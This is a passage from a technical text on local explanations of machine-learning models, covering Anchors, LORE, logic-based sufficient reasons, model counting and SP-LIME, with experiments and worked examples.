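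For the review "not bad", the black box gave 0.8 for the full phrase and at most 0.5 for the three shorter texts. If only outputs above 0.5 count as positive, the full phrase is the only positive text of the four. With all four equally likely, the possible rules are:

| Rule | Matching samples | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | all four | 0.25 | 1 |
| "not" | "not bad", "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
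| "bad" | "not bad", "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | "not bad" | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule is an anchor. LIME with equal weights gave "bad" a coefficient of zero, but the anchor includes the word because "not" alone is insufficient for the prediction.

A rule that fixes every part of an instance matches only that instance, so its precision is always 1. An anchor made of both words in the review "Not bad" is therefore not very informative. In "This movie is not bad", the same anchor would show that the other three words hardly matter to the prediction.

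### Growing a rule one condition at a time

A text with 30 words has about a billion possible rules, so the algorithm builds one up instead of testing them all. It starts with the empty rule, which matches everything, and forms a candidate for each condition it could add. It keeps the candidate with the highest precision and repeats until the rule qualifies as an anchor.

Each round requires estimates of many precisions, and a fixed number of queries per candidate would waste most of them on hopeless rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and a play pays out if a matching sample keeps the prediction. Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, works as follows:

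1. It estimates each candidate's precision from the samples so far, with a lower and an upper confidence bound.
2. It picks the candidate with the highest estimate and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound.
3. It draws one new sample for each of these two, queries the black box and updates their bounds.
4. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound. The 2018 experiments used ε = 0.1.

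The winner's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. If τ lies between the winner's lower and upper bounds, the algorithm keeps sampling until the bounds show whether the rule qualifies.

The "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a share p̂ of n samples kept the prediction, the confidence interval contains every precision q for which

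n × [p̂ log(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))] ≤ β

where β grows as δ shrinks. These intervals are narrow when p̂ is close to 1, as it is for a good anchor. Take β = log(1/0.05), about 3, which ignores a correction for checking the bounds repeatedly. A rule that keeps the prediction every time then needs 59 samples to show that its precision is above 0.95. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes a forerunner of the method, used Hoeffding bounds, which are equally wide at every precision and would require about 600. Borderline rules are much more expensive. If 96% of samples keep the prediction, even the KL bound needs about 2,700 of them.

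The weakness of adding one condition at a time is that the algorithm can never remove one. Suppose a longer review also contains "enjoyable", which has a precision of 0.80 by itself, while "not" and "bad" have 0.68 each and 1 together. The search would start with "enjoyable", so it could never return a rule with only "not" and "bad".

The full algorithm therefore uses beam search, which keeps the B best candidates in each round and extends all of them. With B = 10, as in the 2018 experiments, the search would probably keep both "not" and "bad" in the first round and combine them in the second. It records the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage so far and discards any candidate that covers less, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

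### Anchors for loans, prisoners and pictures

For tables, the sampler fixes the columns named in the rule and takes the rest of each row from real data. One anchor for a model of loan defaults was a credit score of 649 or less. For a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions. The sampling supports their conclusion because the other columns come from people of any race. If the model ignored race, fixing it would not raise the precision, apart from noise.

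For images, the sampler keeps the superpixels in the rule and replaces the rest with another picture. An anchor for "beagle" consisted of parts of the dog's body. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for composites in which the dog was underwater or had a human body.

In one example, a system that answers questions about pictures correctly answered "dog" when asked which animal was in a photograph. The anchor for this answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

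### Precision and coverage against LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on income, rearrest and loan data, using three models for each dataset. They explained predictions in one part of the data, then checked how well each explanation predicted the model's outputs on separate test data. An anchor applies only to rows that meet its conditions. LIME's explanations have no such limit, so the researchers simulated two kinds of reader: one who applied LIME's coefficients to every test row, and one who used them only when they gave a probability above a threshold. They tuned this threshold on the test data to match the anchors' precision.

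| Data and model | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME on every row | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
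| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors were about as precise on real test rows as on their own samples. This is good evidence that the sampler for tables is realistic enough. The gap in precision between anchors and LIME is less impressive, because LIME's coefficients were not meant to apply to every row. At equal precision, LIME covered more rows in five of the nine cases and anchors covered more in four. But a real reader could not tune the threshold this way, and the best value ranged from 67% to 91%.

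The coverage figures also show that one anchor reveals little about a complex model. For the neural network on the rearrest data, a typical anchor applied to about one person in 90.

### Can people predict the model?

In the 2018 user study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course tried to predict models' outputs. For the income and rearrest models, they first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and then a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, and they were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Each student used LIME for one of these models and anchors for the other. They also predicted a question-answering system's answers about two pictures.

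The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, with the percentage of cases answered in brackets.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One from LIME | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |
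| Two from LIME | 89.9 (78.5) | 72.9 (63.1) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 (62.3) | 95.8 (45.4) | – | – |

Students with anchors were also faster. With one explanation of the income model, they took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 28.5 for LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that anchors mainly taught students when to say "I don't know". With one anchor, students predicted about 43% of all the income cases correctly, almost exactly the same as with no explanation. But they got none wrong, compared with about 36% without an explanation. With one LIME explanation, they got about 61% right and 28% wrong. In all four tasks, students made more correct predictions with one LIME explanation than with one anchor, but also more wrong ones.

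This is valuable when a wrong guess has serious consequences, but a test that requires an answer every time cannot measure it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes such a test, in which 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of neural networks for film reviews and income data. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, so the researchers could compare each student's results with their own earlier ones. The researchers also chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, because otherwise students could have done well by guessing the true answer.

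On the income data, accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points with anchors (margin of error ±8.6) and by 11.3 with LIME (±8.8). On film reviews, it changed by 1.7 points with anchors and 1.0 with LIME. Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. The margins are too wide to conclude that anchors don't help or that LIME helps more.

The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how well they did, so the preference for anchors in 2018 is weak evidence that anchors improve understanding. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish preference from understanding. It compared six ways of displaying explanations, including LIME and anchors, and found that comprehension and trust were inversely related when the model was biased.

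### Long rules and unstable neighbourhoods

An anchor is least useful when the prediction is close to changing. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, according to the income model. His anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve features: country, capital losses, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. The anchor shows that almost any change would reverse the prediction, but it applies to hardly anyone else. The researchers suggest that LIME may be more useful here because it shows which features push the prediction in which direction.

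Rare classes cause the same problem. If the black box predicts a class for only 1% of samples, the empty rule has a precision of 0.01, and the conditions have to raise it to 0.95.

Whether a rule meets the threshold also depends on how the samples are drawn. In the "not bad" example, each word not fixed by the rule had a 50% chance of staying. If that chance were 96%, "bad" would have a precision of 0.96 and qualify as an anchor for a positive review. Samples closer to the instance therefore give shorter rules, and an anchor's precision means little to a reader who doesn't know the sampling method.

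### Rules that contradict each other

Two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) thought this unlikely because each rule has high precision. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, tested this by rebuilding the 2018 models for the same three datasets, adding random forests, and generating anchors for all the validation data. They then used a logic solver to look for such pairs.

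They found conflicts for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, the share in conflict ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the rearrest data to 9.4% for logistic regression on the loan data. The conflicts involve inputs that could exist but may not occur in the data, so a user may meet a conflict less often than these figures suggest. The longest rule in each combination had between 12 and 17 conditions.

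Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the model is more accurate, since logistic regression had the most conflicts and was usually the least accurate. The conflicts could also be due to coverage, because logistic regression had the broadest anchors on all three datasets in the 2018 results, and broader rules can overlap more.

Two rules can conflict even when both precisions are correct, because each rule allows up to 5% exceptions and the overlap may fall among them. But a reader who applies one of the rules has no way of knowing this.

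### Anchors on simple text classifiers

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, tested anchors on text classifiers simple enough for a person to know the right explanation. They studied the public code, which differs from the 2018 paper in two ways. It searches for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, since coverage can take a lot of computation. It also replaces words with the placeholder "UNK" by default, while the paper used similar words of the same grammatical type. The code replaces each word outside the anchor with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

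If a word occurs several times, the code removes each occurrence independently with probability 1/2, and as a result the explanation can omit an important word. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and "good" occurs once. If "very" occurs four times, all four are removed in 1 sample out of 16. The rule "good" then has a precision of 0.94, just too low, so the anchor contains both words. With a fifth "very", the precision rises to 0.97 and the anchor is "good" alone. The public code behaved this way over 100 runs.

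The short rule meets the definition of an anchor, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not need "very". LIME avoids this problem because by default it removes all occurrences of a word together. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) found that LIME gives the required words equal importance however often each occurs. Anchors could presumably avoid the problem too by removing all occurrences of a word together.

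For linear classifiers, the method behaves more sensibly. Let λ_j be the classifier's coefficient for word j, v_j the weight that is larger for rarer words, m_j the number of times the word occurs, and a_j the number of those occurrences the anchor fixes. The classifier predicts "positive" if λ₀ + Σ λ_j v_j m_j is above zero. For long texts, Lopardo and colleagues show that

prec(A) ≈ Φ( [λ₀ + ½ Σ λ_j v_j (m_j + a_j)] / [½ √(Σ λ_j² v_j² (m_j − a_j))] )

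where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The top of the fraction is the average score of the samples, in which fixed occurrences always count and the others count half the time. The bottom is the standard deviation of that score.

Fixing one occurrence of a word raises the average by ½λ_j v_j. Under mild conditions, the best anchor therefore consists of the words with the largest λ_j v_j, added in decreasing order until the precision is high enough. LIME's coefficient for a linear model also includes the word's count, so a word with a small λ_j v_j that occurs often can rank high in LIME's list but be missing from the anchor.

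Lopardo and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on three sets of reviews, comparing each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 and 0.32 for the other two sets. For reviews that the classifier rated positive with a probability below 0.75, the three values rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the classifier is very confident, many short rules qualify and the code picks among them more or less at random, so another run may return a different anchor.

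A similar ranking, with each word's gradient in place of λ_j, worked for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. The index was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews. Someone with access to the gradients could therefore predict much of an anchor without running the search.

### The cost of an anchor

The search needs far more queries than a single run of LIME when the rule is long or several candidates are nearly equal. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports an average of 513 seconds per explanation for the language model Llama 3 (8B) on film reviews, compared with 61 seconds for an image classifier and under 10 for models of income data.

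One method speeds up Anchors by reusing old rules. It stores unfinished rules with a precision of about 0.8, along with the inputs they came from. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input and replaces each condition in that input's rule with the closest match in the new input. A rule based on "best" in one review might become a rule based on "nice" in another. The standard Anchors search then adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

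For Llama, this cut the time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. The rules became slightly worse, as their average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 words and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For the income and image models, the method was only about twice as fast. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, so the precision had to reach the threshold with a probability of only 0.4. At the 2018 value of 0.05, both methods would need more queries.

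Another way to save queries is to fit one decision tree to the black box and read the rules from it. *ReasonX* (2026) compared such rules with anchors for 100 instances. The tree's rules had higher precision and coverage on average and took one to two orders of magnitude less time. The anchors were shorter, and the anchor search always returned a rule, whereas the tree sometimes returned none because it could not classify the instance confidently enough.

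### What a precision of 95% guarantees

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that how much an anchor tells a reader about a region of inputs depends on what the reader already knows about the model. If the black box could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 rules out no pattern of predictions on any finite list of other inputs. A deep enough tree can put each input on the list in its own tiny region, with any label, and still give the anchor's prediction for exactly 95% of the samples that match the rule. If the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited, the anchor rules out some patterns.

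The theorem's standard is strict because only conclusions that a reader can draw with certainty count. At 95% precision, a new sample that comes from the same distribution and matches the rule will still probably get the same prediction. That is enough for finding faults in a model, but not for telling a loan applicant who meets every condition what the model will decide, since that applicant may be one of the exceptions.

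An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, because the prediction is the same everywhere in its region. Sampling cannot prove that the precision is exactly 1, however many queries agree. A proof requires methods from logic and access to the model's structure.

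## Other rule-based explanations, and checking rules with logic

An anchor shows which conditions keep a prediction the same, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would change it. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) produces rules for both from one small decision tree. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, for tabular data and black boxes with two possible decisions.

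### How LORE builds its rules

If nearly all the samples around an instance get the same decision, a tree fitted to them has almost nothing to split on. LORE therefore looks for nearby rows on both sides of the decision. It does this with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution. The search starts with 500 copies of the instance and repeats four steps for ten generations:

1. Keep the rows with the highest fitness scores.
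2. Swap the values of two randomly chosen columns between some pairs of rows.
3. Replace some values with random ones, drawn according to how common each value is in the data.
4. Query the black box on the new rows and score them.

The fitness score of a row z is

fitness(z) = [1 if f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

where f is again the predicted class and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Rows with the same decision as the instance score between 1 and 2, with closer rows scoring higher, and rows with the other decision score below 1. The last term lowers the score of exact copies to 1, so the search gains nothing by keeping them. A second run rewards rows with the opposite decision instead. The two runs together supply 1,000 rows, about half on each side. They can take up to 10,000 queries, twice as many as LIME's default for tables.

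LORE then fits an ordinary decision tree to these rows and the black box's decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and the tree has five relevant paths.

| Path through the tree | Decision | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|
| age up to 25, clerk, income up to 900 | deny | 0 |
| age up to 25, clerk, income above 900 | grant | 1 |
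| age 18 to 25, other job | grant | 1 |
| age above 25, other job, income up to 1,500 | grant | 2 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | grant | 2 |

The applicant's own path is the factual rule, which gives the reason for the denial. The counterfactual rules are the paths to the opposite decision on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions. The two counterfactual rules here are that the applicant earns more than 900 or has a different job.

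Counting failed conditions is a crude measure of effort, since a small raise and a change of career both count as one. Some changes are also impossible. In another of the paper's examples, about a high COMPAS risk score, the two counterfactuals are being over 40 and being Native American. Defendants can't change their race, but an auditor would want to know that race affects the prediction.

### LORE against LIME and anchors

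Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on income, COMPAS and German credit data, with three types of black box for each. They measured how often each surrogate matched the black box's decision on the instance being explained. LORE did better than LIME in six of the nine cases, most clearly for random forests. On the COMPAS data, LORE's tree matched the forest for 94% of instances and LIME's surrogate for 83%. On the income data, however, LORE's tree disagreed with the forest for about 10% of instances, so for those people the factual rule gave reasons for a decision the forest had not made.

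LORE's rules had similar precision to anchors and higher coverage, and they varied less between runs. For a support vector machine on the German credit data, the features in LORE's rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.82 over ten runs, compared with 0.32 for anchors. On the COMPAS data, the index was 0.71 for LORE and 0.70 for anchors. The methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. For one applicant in the German data, LORE's rule had four conditions and the anchor had two, and they shared only one, a "critical" credit history.

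The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When the researchers changed an instance just enough to satisfy one, the black box's decision matched the tree's prediction only 59% of the time on average. An applicant who followed LORE's advice would often be rejected again. Simpler ways of choosing the neighbours did worse, at 35% to 50%.

The genetic algorithm mattered less for the factual rules. A simpler method added random rows and repeated those with the rarer decision until the two decisions were balanced. Its trees agreed with the black box on the instance being explained 97% of the time, compared with 96% for LORE. Much of LORE's advantage there may come from balancing the two decisions, which does not require a genetic algorithm.

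A later version, described in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022), addresses several of these faults. It generates several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one, so a single unlucky neighbourhood has less influence. The user can list features that must not change, such as age or race. The method starts again if the merged tree and the black box give different predictions for the instance. It also tests each counterfactual example on the black box and discards those that do not change the prediction.

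*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which proposes a rival method, criticises LORE for creating data with a different distribution from the original and for producing overcomplicated rules. It attributes the overcomplicated rules to trees choosing one split at a time. The change in distribution is partly deliberate, because LORE needs many rows near the decision boundary, where real data may be scarce.

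### Rules about relations between parts

Highlighted patches cannot show whether a network needs a green block to the left of a blue one or just needs both blocks. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, test such relations with LIME-Aleph. It uses LIME to pick the most important patches, records their colours and relative positions, then swaps them two at a time and runs the network on each altered picture. Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then looks for a rule that separates the pictures the network still accepts from those it rejects. For a network trained to detect green to the left of blue, Aleph found exactly that rule from seven pictures. However, the pictures were coloured squares on a grid, and the researchers had supplied the possible colours and relations in advance. *Induction of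 Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) uses the same name for a different method, which explains boosted trees on tabular data.

### Sufficient reasons

LORE's tree can be wrong about the black box, and an anchor allows exceptions, but a sufficient reason always holds. It is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the same prediction for every possible input sharing them, and dropping any value would break the guarantee. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation, because abduction means reasoning from an observation to facts that would explain it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed such explanations with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. The solver needs the whole model written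 as a formula, so the model can't be a black box.

The same three researchers applied the idea to boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). Their small example classifies animals with one tree per class. Each tree tests one feature and returns a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Feature tested | Score if yes | Score if no |
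|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.055 | 0.008 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.285 | −0.055 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.184 | −0.055 |
| Fish | fins | 0.195 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.055 | 0.109 |
| Mammal | gives milk | 0.362 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.029 | −0.045 |

A pit viper is venomous and has a tail and a backbone, but no feathers, fins, milk or legs, so "reptile" gets the highest score, 0.029. To find a sufficient reason, the algorithm starts with all seven values and tries to drop them one by one. Each time, the solver searches for an animal that has the remaining values but gets another class.

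If it drops "venomous" first, the reptile score could fall to −0.045, but every other score is −0.054 or lower, so reptile still wins and the value stays out. If it next drops "tail", amphibian could win with a score of 0.008, so the tail has to stay, as do the other five values. The sufficient reason is therefore no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. For a bear, the single value of giving milk is enough, because its score is higher than any other class can reach.

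The pit viper's sufficient reason leaves out venom, the only feature the reptile tree tests. If the algorithm had tried removing the tail before the venom, it would have dropped the tail and kept the venom. Both six-value sets are valid, and the order in which the algorithm tries the features decides which one the reader sees. Proving that some values are sufficient therefore doesn't prove that the others are unimportant.

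This procedure calls the solver only once for each value, but it does not always find the smallest sufficient set, which is harder to find.

### How many sampled explanations survive a proof

The anchor for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran this kind of check on five datasets, using models with 50 trees per class. They called an explanation optimistic ("wrong" in the table) if any possible input met its conditions but got a different prediction, and pessimistic ("redundant" in the table) if its conditions were sufficient but at least one was unnecessary. LIME does not produce rules, so they treated its top-ranked features as a rule. They set LIME to return as many features as a sufficient reason for the same instance contained.

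| Dataset | LIME: wrong | LIME: redundant | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 7.9% | 80.5% | 1.6% |
| Loans | 24.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Rearrest | 94.1% | 4.6% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 20.6% | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 14.6% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

These figures are strong evidence against treating either method's output as a guarantee, but weaker evidence that the explanations are bad by their own standards. An anchor with a precision of 95% is expected to have exceptions, and a single exception anywhere makes it incorrect under this check. LIME's top features are not meant to be sufficient for the prediction.

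The table also doesn't show that LIME is better than anchors, because LIME's lists were longer, and a rule with more conditions leaves fewer inputs that could contradict it. On the German credit data, anchors had 2.2 conditions on average, while LIME's lists were set to the length of the sufficient reasons, which averaged 9.0.

A wrong explanation can be a useful starting point for a correct one. The repair algorithm first tries to drop the values that the explanation left out, so it tends to keep those the explanation included. Checking an explanation took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. Repairing one took 8 seconds on the German data, and finding the smallest sufficient set took 63 seconds.

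### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how often anchors fail, which a single counterexample cannot show. They wrote the model, the anchor and the set of valid inputs as one logical formula, whose solutions are the valid inputs that match the anchor. They then used counting to find the anchor's precision, which is the fraction of solutions that keep the prediction.

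They used binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every signal between layers is −1 or 1. Each neuron then only compares a whole number with a threshold, which is easy to express in logic.

There are far too many solutions to list, so a program called ApproxMC estimates the number. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) explains that ApproxMC adds random conditions that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half, until few enough remain to count. If 10 conditions leave 30 solutions, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁰, or about 31,000.

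The team computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The anchor software reported an average precision above 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the reported and counted precision, first for all possible inputs and then for those that differ from the instance in at most half of the features outside the anchor.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
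|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rearrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

For the income model, an anchor that was supposed to hold almost always therefore held for only about two thirds of all the inputs it covered. This figure is more informative than the share of wrong anchors because it shows that there were many exceptions.

### Proofs about impossible inputs

Both studies count every combination of feature values as a possible input unless someone rules it out. In the income data, for example, a female husband who has never married counts as much as any real person. Anchors are meant to hold for inputs like the real data, and in the 2018 tests on real rows, which used other models, their precision was at least 93%. So the gaps probably come more from which inputs the studies include than from errors in the anchor software's estimates.

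The same problem can make a sufficient reason longer than necessary. The reason for the pit viper includes "no feathers" only because the solver allows for legless animals with feathers. But the toad is a real animal, so not every counterexample can be dismissed as unrealistic. Ignatiev and colleagues do not report how many of their counterexamples were realistic.

One remedy is to tell the software which inputs are impossible. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, let users do this by adding logical constraints to LIME's sampler. For data on a bank's clients, one constraint is that a client has no date of previous contact if and only if the bank has never contacted them. With four such constraints, two of the five most important features for one client changed. The quality of the result depends on the constraints, however,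 and another of the four excludes some real people by requiring every student to be unmarried and under 35.

Shrotri and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the counting study, also concede that having to write the model as a Boolean formula severely limits the counting method. The networks in that study had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formula for the income model already had 50,000 variables. The method Shrotri and colleagues propose only needs to query the black box. It estimates how often the surrogate and the black box agree, with a stated margin of error, but can't prove that there are no exceptions.

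### Probabilistic reasons and work up to 2026

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) covers probabilistic versions of sufficient reasons. Each is a small set of input values that keeps the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.8, rather than with certainty. This is similar to an anchor, except that the probability is computed from the model's structure instead of estimated from samples. That probability still depends on which inputs are counted and how likely each one is.

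Allowing exceptions also makes it harder to tell when a set is as small as possible. Suppose a model reads two codes, each with ten equally likely values, and accepts an input if both codes are 1 or neither is. For an input with both codes equal to 1, the probability of acceptance is 1 if both values are fixed, 0.1 if only one is, and 0.82 if neither is. With a threshold of 0.8, an algorithm that drops one value at a time would stop at two values, although none are needed. A set like this, from which no single value can be dropped, is called locally minimal. Checking that a set is locally minimal is much easier than checking whether any smaller set would meet the threshold.

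Logical methods have continued to improve for particular kinds of model. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) applies them to classifiers that can decline to decide. It repeats the objection that an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Anchors can fit inputs that get different predictions, or can include irrelevant features. The 2025 paper on binarized networks introduces a counter that works directly on the network's constraints, without first translating them into a much longer formula. The counter also produces certificates that a separate program can check.

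Bobek and colleagues noted in 2026 that most rule-based explainers still rely on a local neighbourhood. They named LORE and LUX among those that fit shallow trees to artificial samples. These methods only need to query the model, so they work even when it is too large to write as a formula or its owners keep it secret.

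## From local explanations to a summary of the whole model

LIME, anchors and LORE explain one prediction at a time, but someone deciding whether to use a model has to judge it as a whole. The LIME paper addresses this with SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"), which chooses a few instances whose explanations are worth reading. Later methods combine many explanations into one ranking of features, a few linear models or a set of rules.

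### Picking explanations to read

SP-LIME first explains every instance in a collection. It stores the results in a matrix W with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in explanation i, or zero if the explanation leaves the feature out. A feature's importance is the square root of its column's sum:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

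The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. For SP-LIME, the coverage of a set V of instances is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j × [1 if W_ij > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0]

Each feature counts once, so a second explanation with the same words adds no coverage. Finding the set of B instances with the highest coverage is too slow for large collections, so SP-LIME picks greedily, repeatedly adding the instance that raises coverage most.

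The following table shows invented explanations for four newsgroup posts.

| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "faith" | "Re" | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Column sum | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | |
| Importance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

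With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks post 1 first. Post 4 would then add nothing, post 2 would add 0.4 for "faith" and post 3 would add 0.5 for "God", so SP-LIME picks post 3 and reaches a coverage of 2.2. Posts 2 and 3 together would have covered all five words, for a coverage of 2.6, so the greedy choice achieves 85% of the best coverage.

Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. An instance never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. If the current picks fall short of the best possible coverage by some gap, adding all B instances of the best set would close it. Their individual gains must therefore add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/B of it. The greedy pick gains at least as much as that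 instance, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/B of the previous gap. After B picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e. For a budget of two, the guarantee is 75%.

The guarantee applies to this definition of coverage, which is crude. In the example, post 1 covers "Re" even though the word's coefficient is only 0.04. In a table with ten or fewer columns, LIME's default explanation includes every column. If W has one column for each table column, every instance covers every feature, and SP-LIME has no basis for choosing among them.

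### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with simulated users, who had to choose the better of two random forests. The researchers added ten artificial words to the product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then repeatedly trained pairs of forests until the two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart, so users could not identify the better forest from validation accuracy.

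The simulated user read B explanations for each forest, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, the user chose the right forest more often with LIME than with a baseline that removes words one at a time. Submodular pick clearly beat random pick when the user saw only a few explanations. Real people might not recognise every artificial word they see, as the simulated user did.

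The next experiment used crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They compared the classifier that had learned from newsgroup headers with a version trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. To measure how well each classifier worked outside the newsgroup data, the researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

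| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | Outside web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the test posts would have chosen the wrong classifier. The workers saw six documents, with each classifier's six-word explanations side by side. Each combination of explanation method and picking method had 100 workers. Most workers chose the better classifier in every condition, and they did so most often with LIME and submodular pick.

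No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study that provides some indirect evidence. People in that study looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still did not notice its serious problems.

### Repairing a classifier by deleting words

Other crowd workers tried to improve the original classifier. Each saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten workers did this in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then marked words for each of these ten classifiers, which produced 50 more, and five others did the same for each of the 50, which produced 250.

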